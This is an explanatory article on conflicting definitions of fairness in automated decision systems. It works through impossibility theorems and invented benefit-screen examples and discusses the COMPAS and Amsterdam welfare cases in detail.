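# Multi-stakeholder fairness conflicts: how competing definitions of fairness arise and how they can be reconciled

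## What fairness definitions measure and who has a stake in them

Multi-stakeholder fairness conflicts arise when an automated system makes or informs decisions about people, and the parties with a stake in those decisions judge the system by different tests of fairness. Banks use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, employers to shortlist applicants, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Online platforms use similar software to choose which jobs, homes or songs to show a visitor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a structure that most of these systems share. The system uses known facts about a person to predict something not yet known, such as whether the person will repay a loan. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action. The simplest rule is to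 act on everyone whose score passes a threshold.

Such systems have done serious harm. Baumann's examples include a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, which disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued people for the money. Concern about cases like these led researchers to write down fairness definitions, also called "criteria" or "metrics", which are testable conditions that a system must meet to count as fair in one respect. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan sort the dozens of existing definitions into three families by what must be equal across groups: how often the system selects people, how often it makes mistakes about them, or how often the predicted outcome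 occurs among people with the same score.

### Four outcomes and the measures built from them

Suppose a city screens benefit applications for errors, flags some for investigation, and lets the rest through. A flagged application is a true positive if it contains a real error and a false positive if it does not. An application that is let through is a false negative if it contains a real error and a true negative if it does not.

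"Positive" here means "flagged", which is bad for the applicant. In hiring it usually means "accepted", so the mistake that hurts applicants is the false negative, which turns away a good candidate. *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion, so it is worth checking which meaning an author uses before comparing figures.

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Real errors appear in 200 applications from group A and 400 from group B. A group's base rate is the share of the group that has the property being predicted, so the base rates are 20% and 40%. The screen flags 250 people in group A, 150 of them correctly, and 500 people in group B, 300 of them correctly. It therefore wrongly flags 100 people in A and 200 in B, and misses 50 applications with real errors in A and 100 in B.

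| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | correctly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | missed ÷ everyone with an error | 25% | 25% |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ whole group | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without an error | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 10% | 20% |

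An auditor who looked only at the top two rows would pass this screen. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since three in five are correct, which makes the false discovery rate (one minus the predictive value) 40%. An applicant whose form contains an error has the same one-in-four chance of not being flagged. The screen would also pass a less familiar test listed in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), which compares the ratio of missed errors to wrong flags across groups. Here that ratio is one to two in both.

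The other three rows look much worse. Statistical parity requires the screen to flag every group at the same rate, but the screen flags group B twice as often as group A. The false positive rate matters most to applicants who filled in everything correctly. One in eight of them faces an investigation in group A, and one in three in group B. The false positive share counts the same wrongly flagged people but divides by the whole group, so it measures how much needless investigation the group as a whole bears. The two measures have similar names, and people mix them up, but a group in which most applications contain errors can have a high false positive rate and a low false positive share.

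Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. The invented screen fails this test because only its false negative rate is the same across groups.

Calibration concerns the score behind the flag. If the screen gives each application a score between 0 and 1, the score is calibrated when, within each group, 60% of the applications scored 0.6 contain errors, 30% of those scored 0.3 do, and so on. Predictive value is a coarser measure because it lumps together everyone above the threshold. *Classification* points out that a calibrated score of 0.6 describes the set of people who received it and reveals nothing definite about any one of them. It also notes that ordinary machine learning tends to produce calibration by group without anyone aiming for it, as long as the model can infer group membership from the data.

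Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained its results by group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city's original model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants also had a higher false positive rate (43.88% against 25.86%) and a higher false positive share (17.68% against 13.70%). By all three measures, non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants (39.60% against 33.33%), so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Which group appeared worse off therefore depended on the definition. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unwarranted investigations evenly.

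All of these calculations assume that we know which applications contain real errors. Amsterdam took its training labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in American pretrial decisions, where re-arrest records are used to measure crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data, and error rates computed from the data will be distorted too. No one can observe whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released. The formulas also treat every mistake of one type as equally bad, though refusing someone a loan for education probably does more damage than refusing a similar one for a holiday home.

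### What a table of group rates misses

The city could give the invented screen statistical parity by flagging another 250 applicants in group A at random. Both groups would then have a flag rate of 50%, but those 250 people would face investigation purely by chance. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used broadly similar examples to argue that a system can satisfy statistical parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals.

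Their alternative, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. A metric *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how far apart two people *x* and *y* are for the task at hand, from 0 (alike in every relevant way) to 1. The system assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the difference between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between them. If two applications are 0.05 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most five percentage points. A screen that flagged everybody with the same probability would satisfy this constraint but be useless, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system that minimizes its operator's expected loss while obeying the constraint. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity only when the metric places the two groups close together. If one group has twice the base rate of the other,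 a sensible metric may well place them some distance apart.

The similarity metric that individual fairness requires is hard to obtain. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates this with two job applicants who each have a year of relevant experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. An employer who has not thought about it in advance has no good way to say how far apart they are. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a metric specific to each task had kept individual fairness out of practical use, and proposed approximating the metric by questioning a human arbiter. Dwork and colleagues had expected the metric to come from outside the operator, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and to stay open to public argument. That seems right, but it means that the dispute over fairness continues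 as a dispute over the metric.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made: whether the person gets proper reasons, a hearing, and a way to correct errors. The table in the invented example doesn't show whether the city would listen to the 300 wrongly flagged applicants. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that bureaucracies developed these protections because officials are fallible and sometimes arbitrary, and that software can remove them. A borrower can tell a loan officer about a mistake in a credit file, but an online form may have no place to report it. The chapter also describes an automated assessment for state-provided care in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

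People may want an explanation even when the decision was correct. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute use "recourse" to mean guidance on the easiest way for a person to overturn a decision, and say people need it whether or not anyone made an error. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) traces a class of documented harms, especially false accusations of welfare fraud, to missing explanations and appeals. An audit of group error rates at the design stage would not have provided either.

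### The parties

The word "stakeholder" seems to have been coined in the early 1960s as a play on "stockholder". *Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues) adapts the definition that the management scholar R. Edward Freeman made standard. For automated decisions, this means a stakeholder is any person or organization that affects the system's decisions or is affected by them.

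The first stakeholders in the benefit screen are the decision subjects, the people whom the system scores, flags, ranks or selects. The city operates the system. A developer, often a private firm, builds the model and may have its reputation or a contract at stake. A regulator enforces the law on discrimination and data. The public pays for the benefit and relies on it being available.

Errors can also harm third parties who never appear in the data. Wrongly investigating a parent can affect the children at home. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a bank that denies one family member a loan, which makes it harder for another to repay theirs. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that the restaurants a food delivery app recommends affect its drivers' routes and workload.

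Interests can also differ within each of these parties. Honest applicants and applicants with errors in their forms want different things from the screen, and so may groups A and B. An operator's departments have competing demands. Aims also vary widely in hiring, where *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) describes candidates who want a fair chance of being seen, recruiters who want relevant matches, and regulatory constraints such as the proportional representation of protected groups.

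Researchers have rarely asked every stakeholder group what it considers fair. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Kaya and Bogers found several studies of one group's views on fairness, but only one earlier study that tried to understand the views of several groups. Its researchers interviewed 23 employees of Kiva, a micro-lending platform, about lenders, borrowers and lending partners, but did not involve those groups directly. Claims about what stakeholders want therefore often rest on what an operator's staff believe they want. *Fair Agents* (2026) calls it a fundamental challenge to determine whose conception of fairness a system represents, and notes that the field leans towards narrow definitions that are easy to handle mathematically.

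### Where the conflicts come from

Some definitions are logically incompatible. The invented screen has equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, but unequal false positive rates. When base rates differ, no screen that catches some real errors and wrongly flags some correct applications can equalise all three. This incompatibility lay behind the public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts. Even when the parties want to agree, somebody has to give up a definition or accept an approximation to it.

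Other definitions could be satisfied together if a resource were less scarce. Suppose the city can afford to have a second official re-read 250 of the 750 flagged applications, and that re-reading always exposes a wrong flag. Group B asks for equal false positive shares. Giving it all 250 readings would remove about 100 of its wrong flags and leave each group with a share of 10%. Group A asks that everyone flagged have the same chance of a second reading, which would leave shares of roughly 6.7% for group A and 13.3% for group B. About 200 people are wrongly investigated either way, and the groups disagree about who they should be. With 750 readings, the city could satisfy both demands. Narayanan observes that there is often no neutral way to allocate scarce resources, only trade-offs between the needs of different people and groups. A bigger budget can at least reduce this kind of conflict.

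A budget helps much less when the parties disagree about what fairness is for. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) models a decision maker, the decision subjects and a "social planner", in effect a regulator, who judges how benefits and harms are distributed across groups. That judgement depends on the planner's theory of justice. Suppose two planners agree that one policy gives both groups an average benefit of 5, and that another gives them 6 and 9. An egalitarian planner, who penalises gaps, prefers the first policy. A planner who follows the philosopher John Rawls looks to the worst-off group and prefers the second. Parties can also dispute whether a definition measures fairness at all. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates do not track anything about fairness.

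Sometimes the disagreement is about whether the system should exist. According to reporting the Pulitzer Center published in June 2025, an outside adviser saw "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using Amsterdam's welfare algorithm on real people, while Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed its pilot, was proud of it and hoped it would remove bias. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that this question should come before any comparison between groups. In their example, facial analysis, narrowing the racial gap in error rates does not address the objection that the technology serves oppressive purposes.

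## When two fairness definitions cannot both hold

The invented benefit screen has the same predictive value (60%) and false negative rate (25%) in both groups, but its false positive rate is 12.5% in group A and 33.3% in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that some gap in error rates is unavoidable when predictive value is equal and base rates differ. She studied COMPAS, but her short arithmetic proof applies to any system that flags people.

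### The identity behind the conflict

A group of *N* people has a base rate *p*, a false positive rate (FPR), a false negative rate (FNR) and a positive predictive value (PPV).

1. The group contains *pN* people with the property. The screen catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, and wrong flags are the remaining 1 − PPV. The number of wrong flags is therefore the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV.
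3. The group contains (1 − *p*)*N* people without the property. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 33.3% for group B. Only the first factor, the odds of having the property, differs between the groups. Group B's odds are 2.67 times group A's, so its false positive rate is also 2.67 times as high.

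If the city cuts group B's false positive rate to 12.5%, wrong flags in B must fall from 200 to 75. If the screen still catches 300 of B's 400 real errors, 300 of its 375 flags are correct, and its predictive value in B rises to 80%, compared with 60% in A. A flag on someone in group A is then twice as likely to be a mistake. The city could instead hold B's predictive value at 60%, but then the screen could make only about 112 correct flags in B and would miss 72% of B's errors. Or the city could leave B unchanged and wrongly flag 267 people in A rather than 100, which would lower A's predictive value to 36%. Only a screen that never flags anyone wrongly avoids these trade-offs, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

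In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.63. At any cutoff where COMPAS had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for the two groups, black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.63 times as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The actual false negative rate was lower for black defendants, which raises the ratio further, and the newsroom ProPublica reported that it was nearly two. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at the higher cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

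Amsterdam faced the same constraint. The rates that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the city's original model imply base rates of roughly 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Because these base rates differ, no adjustment of that model could have equalised all three measures unless it eliminated every mistake.

### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

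- **Calibration within groups:** every score is accurate in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone with the property and 0 to everyone without it.

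The proof starts from calibration. A hundred people scored 0.3 contribute 30 to the group's total score, and 30 of them have the property. Adding up over all scores, the group's total score equals the number of people in it who have the property. Now let *y* be the average score of people with the property and *x* the average score of people without it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

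*x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

For group A, *x* = 0.25(1 − *y*), and for group B, *x* = 0.67(1 − *y*). If applications with errors score 0.6 on average in both groups, correct applications average 0.10 in A and 0.27 in B. Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, but the two lines meet only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and the conflict would disappear.

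The limit applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human judgement, so a caseworker who estimated each probability by hand would face it too. Hiding group membership from the system doesn't help. If base rates are equal, the city can always satisfy the three conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, but that would be useless for choosing whom to investigate. Unless the most accurate scores happen to be balanced already, any scores that satisfy all three conditions will be less accurate.

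One response is to keep calibration and settle for a single balance condition. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that this is often possible but that the method is unattractive. Suppose correct applications have an average score of 0.10 in group A and 0.13 in group B, and the developer cannot improve the scores in B. The best remaining option is to make the scores in A worse by choosing a third of the group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate of 0.2. This raises the average for correct applications in A to 0.13, but nobody in group B benefits. Pleiss and colleagues expected most practitioners to object to such random changes in health care or criminal justice, and suggested that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

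### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Statistical parity conflicts with calibration for a simple reason: the average of a group's calibrated scores is its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. Its conflict with equalized odds needs a separate argument. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, begin from the fact that a group's flag rate is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one flag rate from the other leaves

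difference in flag rates = (difference in base rates) × [(1 − FNR) − FPR]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the rate at which the screen flags applications with errors and the rate at which it flags correct ones. With a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in both groups, this difference is 62.5 points. Because the base rates differ by 20 points, the flag rates differ by 12.5 points, with 25% of group A flagged and 37.5% of group B. If the base rates stay the same, closing that gap requires the bracketed term to be zero. The screen would then flag correct and incorrect applications equally often, making it no better than random selection.

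Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. One third of experienced workers would repay on time, against 10% of young workers. The bank preselects 30% of each group, including 70% of the reliable payers in each. But it also preselects 25.6% of the young workers who would not repay on time, compared with 10% of the experienced workers who would not. Statistical parity holds because the bank preselects the same share of each group, but equalized odds fails because it preselects unreliable payers at different rates.

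This matters for Dutch organisations that use risk profiles. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights advises them to check whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, prove that this test is equivalent to statistical parity and note that the institute's framework does not explicitly mention error rates. An auditor who follows the framework could pass a risk profile with very unequal false positive rates, or fail one with equal rates. The researchers recommend examining base rates before relying on the test. This is sensible but difficult, because auditors often choose statistical parity when they lack reliable information about who has the property being screened for.

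### Combinations that remain possible

Defrance and De Bie (2023) asked which sets of definitions a system can satisfy together. They considered seven common measures for yes-or-no decisions about two groups: the flag rate, the false negative rate, the false positive rate, the predictive value, the false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who have the property), overall accuracy, and the ratio of missed cases to wrong flags. They treated each group's four outcomes as unknowns, wrote each requirement that a measure be equal across groups as an equation, and solved the equations. They counted a set as possible if, across a range of unequal base rates, the outcomes could still vary over a range of values.

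All 21 pairs passed. Only five of the 35 sets of three did, and no set of four. Counting the sets to which no further measure can be added, Defrance and De Bie arrive at twelve "maximal" sets, seven pairs and the five triples. The triples look less generous after a little algebra:

| Measures equal in both groups | What this takes when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Flag rate, false negative rate, false positive rate | Random flagging |
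| False negative rate, false positive rate, accuracy | The two error rates must be the same number, such as 20% each |
| False negative rate, predictive value, ratio of missed cases to wrong flags | Nothing extra: the third follows from the first two |
| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of missed cases to wrong flags | Nothing extra: the third follows from the first two |
| Predictive value, false omission rate, accuracy | A flag must be right as often as a decision not to flag |

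The first row is the random screen that Bargh and colleagues describe, so it is only technically possible. The invented benefit screen belongs in the third row, which is why it passed the unfamiliar ratio test as well as the two better-known ones. In practice, the parties can usually have two independent equalities, and occasionally a third if they accept a restriction on the kind of errors the system makes. Even when a combination is arithmetically possible, a developer may be unable to build a useful model that achieves it.

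*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that calibration and equal error rates can sometimes both hold if the score and the decision are treated as separate outputs. The score must be calibrated, and the decision must have equal error rates across groups, with the same cutoff for everyone. This is possible when some decision rule with equal error rates has, in each group, a positive predictive value at least as high as the cutoff and a false omission rate below it.

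The adjusted benefit screen, with error rates of 12.5% and 25% in both groups, meets these conditions at a cutoff of 0.5. In group A, 60% of flagged applications and 6.7% of unflagged ones contain errors. In group B, the figures are 80% and 16%. The city can use these four percentages as scores. Each score is accurate for the people who receive it, the cutoff of 0.5 produces the intended flags, and the two groups have the same error rates. The scheme would fail at a cutoff of 0.7 because the flagged applications in group A score only 60%.

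The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to those scores. Correct applications have an average score of 0.13 in group A and 0.24 in group B, and the predictive values remain unequal. The separation works because changing an applicant's score does not change the decision unless the score crosses the cutoff.

Using only four scores would discard most of the city's information, so Reich and Vijaykumar built an algorithm that looks for the most accurate scores meeting both conditions. On the Broward County data, with a cutoff of 0.54, it removed the reported racial disparities in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lending decision, using an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Here they equalised only the share of creditworthy people approved in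 two groups, those with more education and those with less. The most accurate model approved 79.5% of creditworthy people in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group. Their method approved 72.7% in each and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Leaving out the sensitive variables, a common precaution, gave approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

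The method needs informative data, randomises some people's scores, and assumes that the decision maker applies a known cutoff, or at least one within a known range. A judge who weighs the score against other things may react differently to a 0.6 and a 0.8, so equal error rates at the official cutoff would not ensure equal error rates in that judge's decisions. In that setting, the more pessimistic result of Pleiss and colleagues seems the better guide.

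### How far near-equality can go

The theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures at once, but one gap can sometimes be narrowed without widening another. If better records raised the benefit screen's predictive value to 80% in both groups, with the false negative rate still at 25%, the false positive rates would fall to 4.7% and 12.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 20.8 points to 7.8, and the other two measures would still be equal across the groups. Developers can sometimes narrow gaps without new data too. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that moves people between score bands, with different probabilities for each group. In the paper's experiments, the program improved statistical parity, equalized odds and equality of predictive value together, with little loss of performance.

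Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates lie within *f*(ε) of each other or prediction is within *f*(ε) of perfect, where *f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾). For a tolerance of 1%, *f* is about 0.105. The base rates of groups A and B differ by 0.2, which is more than this, so applications with errors would need an average score of at least 0.895. For a tolerance of 5%, *f* is about 0.32, which is more than the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer restricts the scores for these groups. The bound is loose, though. Solving the equations for these groups directly, with the same 5% tolerance, shows that applications with errors would still need an average score of about 0.82 or more, which is very high for a welfare screen.

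In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) measured tolerance in percentage points instead and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They first replaced predictive value with accuracy, which gives a simple formula. If the base rates differ by *d* and each measure may differ by up to *t*, where *t* is at most half of *d*, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can satisfy the three tolerances is 4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*². For base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of two points leaves 36% of the pairs and a tolerance of five points leaves 75%. When they went back to predictive value, they had to count solutions by computer. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance, all of them at equal base rates, to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

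They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian and Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes records and an American population survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as travel time to work and race. For each combination, an optimisation program looked for a set of people whose selection would give all groups similar false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values. In the main results, 30% of the people selected had to be false positives. The program found a suitable set for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 cases. One failure was the German exam in the Ukrainian data, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban ones. The base rates for travel time by race were slightly further apart but nearer 50%, and the program succeeded when selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people.

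This is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The program had access to the true outcomes when it chose whom to select, so the experiment shows that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that finds one. Success at a single selection size is also an easy standard to meet. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, the program succeeded only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. At 5%, it misses about 94% of the people at risk, and when a screen misses nearly everyone in both groups, their false negative rates cannot differ much.

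Still, the basic claim holds for the benefit screen. Suppose the city improves the screen so that it catches 150 of the 200 real errors in group A, with 45 wrong flags, and 280 of the 400 in group B, with 62 wrong flags.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 76.9% | 81.9% | 5.0 points |
| False negative rate | 25% | 30% | 5.0 points |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 10.3% | 4.7 points |

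The base rates are as far apart as ever, and all three gaps are within five points.

An honest applicant in group B might still object, because she is 1.8 times as likely to be needlessly investigated as an honest applicant in group A. That ratio is close to the disparity ProPublica reported for COMPAS. A tolerance in percentage points allows even larger ratios when errors are rarer. False positive rates of 1% and 6% also pass a five-point test, although one is six times the other. Chouldechova shows that if every flag brings the same extra penalty, the difference between the two groups' average extra penalty for innocent people equals that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If each investigation froze payments for eight weeks, a gap of 4.7 points would mean that honest applicants in group B waited, on average, less than three days longer than those in group A. But the whole loss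 would fall on a minority of households, each going eight weeks without money, and more of them would be in group B.

Bell and colleagues answer that the tolerance should depend on the setting, and that practitioners should fix it in advance after consulting stakeholders and subject experts. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, likewise want developers to keep conflicting measures and define explicit tolerance bands, because dropping a measure also drops the view of fairness behind it. This is a good but limited reply. It lets group B argue, before the screen goes live, for a stricter limit or for a limit on the ratio of the rates.

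A limit on the ratio, however, brings back much of the original conflict. Better prediction shrinks the gap in points, but as long as predictive values and false negative rates are equal, group B's false positive rate stays at 2.67 times group A's unless the screen stops making wrong flags altogether. To bring B's rate down to 1.25 times A's in the improved screen, while catching the same number of real errors, the city would have to cut B's wrong flags from 62 to 42. The screen's predictive value would then be 87% in B and 77% in A, twice the five-point gap the city had allowed.

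## Why different parties favour different definitions

The head of investigations in the invented city and an honest applicant in group B could accept every figure in the benefit screen's results and still disagree about which one shows whether the screen is fair. A common explanation is that each definition suits the position of a particular party. The argument has four steps:

1. The parties bear different errors. The 300 applicants whom the screen wrongly flags each face a needless investigation. The city loses some staff time on those cases, and it also bears the cost of the 150 errors that the screen misses.
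2. They know different things when they judge the screen. An official who opens a flagged file knows about the flag, but not yet whether the form contains an error. An applicant who filled in her form correctly knows that much, but not whether the screen will flag her. A local reporter may know neither fact about anyone, and see only how many people in each group face investigation.
3. Each party has reason to start from what it knows and ask about what it doesn't. The official asks how often a flagged form contains an error, which is the predictive value. The honest applicant asks how often the screen flags a correct form, which is the false positive rate. The reporter asks how often the screen flags members of each group.
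4. A party that wants equal treatment will want its own figure to be equal across groups. The official's figure is the same in groups A and B, but the honest applicant's and the reporter's are not, so only the official is satisfied.

In the conference tutorial *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, Narayanan (2018) matched parties to fairness measures for criminal risk scores. A decision maker wants to know how many of the people labelled high-risk will reoffend, so looks at predictive value. A defendant wants to know the chance of being labelled high-risk by mistake, so looks at the false positive rate. Society may ask whether the selected group is demographically balanced, which statistical parity measures. Narayanan told computer scientists to welcome the growing number of definitions and stop looking for a single correct one, because technical considerations cannot settle a moral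 debate.

The argument works better for some systems than for others. A benefit applicant may know that her form is correct, but a defendant awaiting trial can't be sure of avoiding arrest for the next two years, and a borrower can't be sure of repaying a loan. Defendants and borrowers must therefore care about false positives mainly because of the first step, the harm they would suffer. The difference in knowledge also disappears once the outcomes are in, because an auditor can then see both the labels and what happened afterwards, and can calculate every measure. The argument therefore explains why each party initially prefers a definition better than it explains why anyone should keep that preference.

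### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known test of the argument is the dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software that Northpointe, now called equivant, developed. In Broward County, most defendants answered a questionnaire when the jail booked them, and COMPAS used their answers to score several risks, including reoffending, from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

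ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the scores. They obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched pretrial defendants to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if the records showed an arrest for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The results for black and white defendants follow from ProPublica's published counts:

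| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the software made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but of different kinds. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to be labelled low risk. ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same later record of arrest, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to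 receive a higher score. The model left out the defendants' other answers to the questionnaire, so it can't show that race itself changed anyone's score.

Northpointe replied that its test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. It said the gap in error rates naturally resulted from applying an unbiased score to groups with different score distributions. It also said ProPublica's error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This is the argument from knowledge, made on behalf of judges, who can't tell from a score whether a defendant will stay out of trouble and so can't apply a rate that describes only people who will.

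ProPublica accepted that a group with more arrests would have more people labelled higher risk. But it said that while the product served its customers, mainly judges, it looked very different to defendants who had been wrongly labelled. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected to the number of errors as well as their distribution, since about 40% of the higher-risk labels were wrong.

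These measures are easy to confuse. ProPublica's reply mistakenly describes 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* defendants whom COMPAS misclassified. They are the shares of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS labelled higher-risk (805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants). Among defendants labelled higher-risk, the disparity is reversed, since 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest.

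The same counts show what each side's measure protected. If black defendants who did not reoffend had faced the white false positive rate, 421 of them would have been labelled higher-risk instead of 805, and the other 384 might have had a better chance of release. But if COMPAS had still identified the same number of reoffenders, its higher-risk label would have been wrong for 24% of the black defendants who received it and 41% of the white ones. Judges would have needed to interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race, which is what Northpointe's measure guards against.

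A later check of the data supports ProPublica's complaint more than Northpointe's defence. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica assembled its data inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it lowers the label's predictive value. If the error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the share of all defendants labelled higher-risk who were arrested again falls from 61% to about 52%. The racial gap in false positives therefore remains, and the label is less informative for judges than either side had assumed.

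### What else the parties disagreed about

The COMPAS dispute fits Narayanan's mapping well, but a vendor spoke for the judges and a newsroom spoke for the defendants. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) draws on Angèle Christin's interviews with people working in the courts. One senior judge told her, "I don't look at the numbers", and was content for the same case to come out differently two weeks later. Some probation officers changed the information they entered until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved. Legislatures had promoted risk scores as a cure for judges' biases. "The decision maker" in the mapping therefore covers several parties, and some of them had little interest in equal predictive value because they did not trust the tool.

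Mulligan and colleagues developed a "fairness analytic", a set of questions to help people from different disciplines work out what each means by fairness. Four of its dimensions are especially useful for understanding the COMPAS dispute.

| Dimension | Question | Competing answers about COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What should fairness provide? | The same rating for the same measured risk (courts and Northpointe), or similar error rates across groups as well (ProPublica) |
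| Subject | For whom or what is fairness at stake? | The accused, or victims too; the model's outputs, or the conduct of the justice system |
| Scope | How widely does fairness apply? | Across all cases, or in the particular case of one defendant |
| Boundary | Which system has to be fair? | The scores alone, the scores as judges use them, or pretrial detention as a whole |

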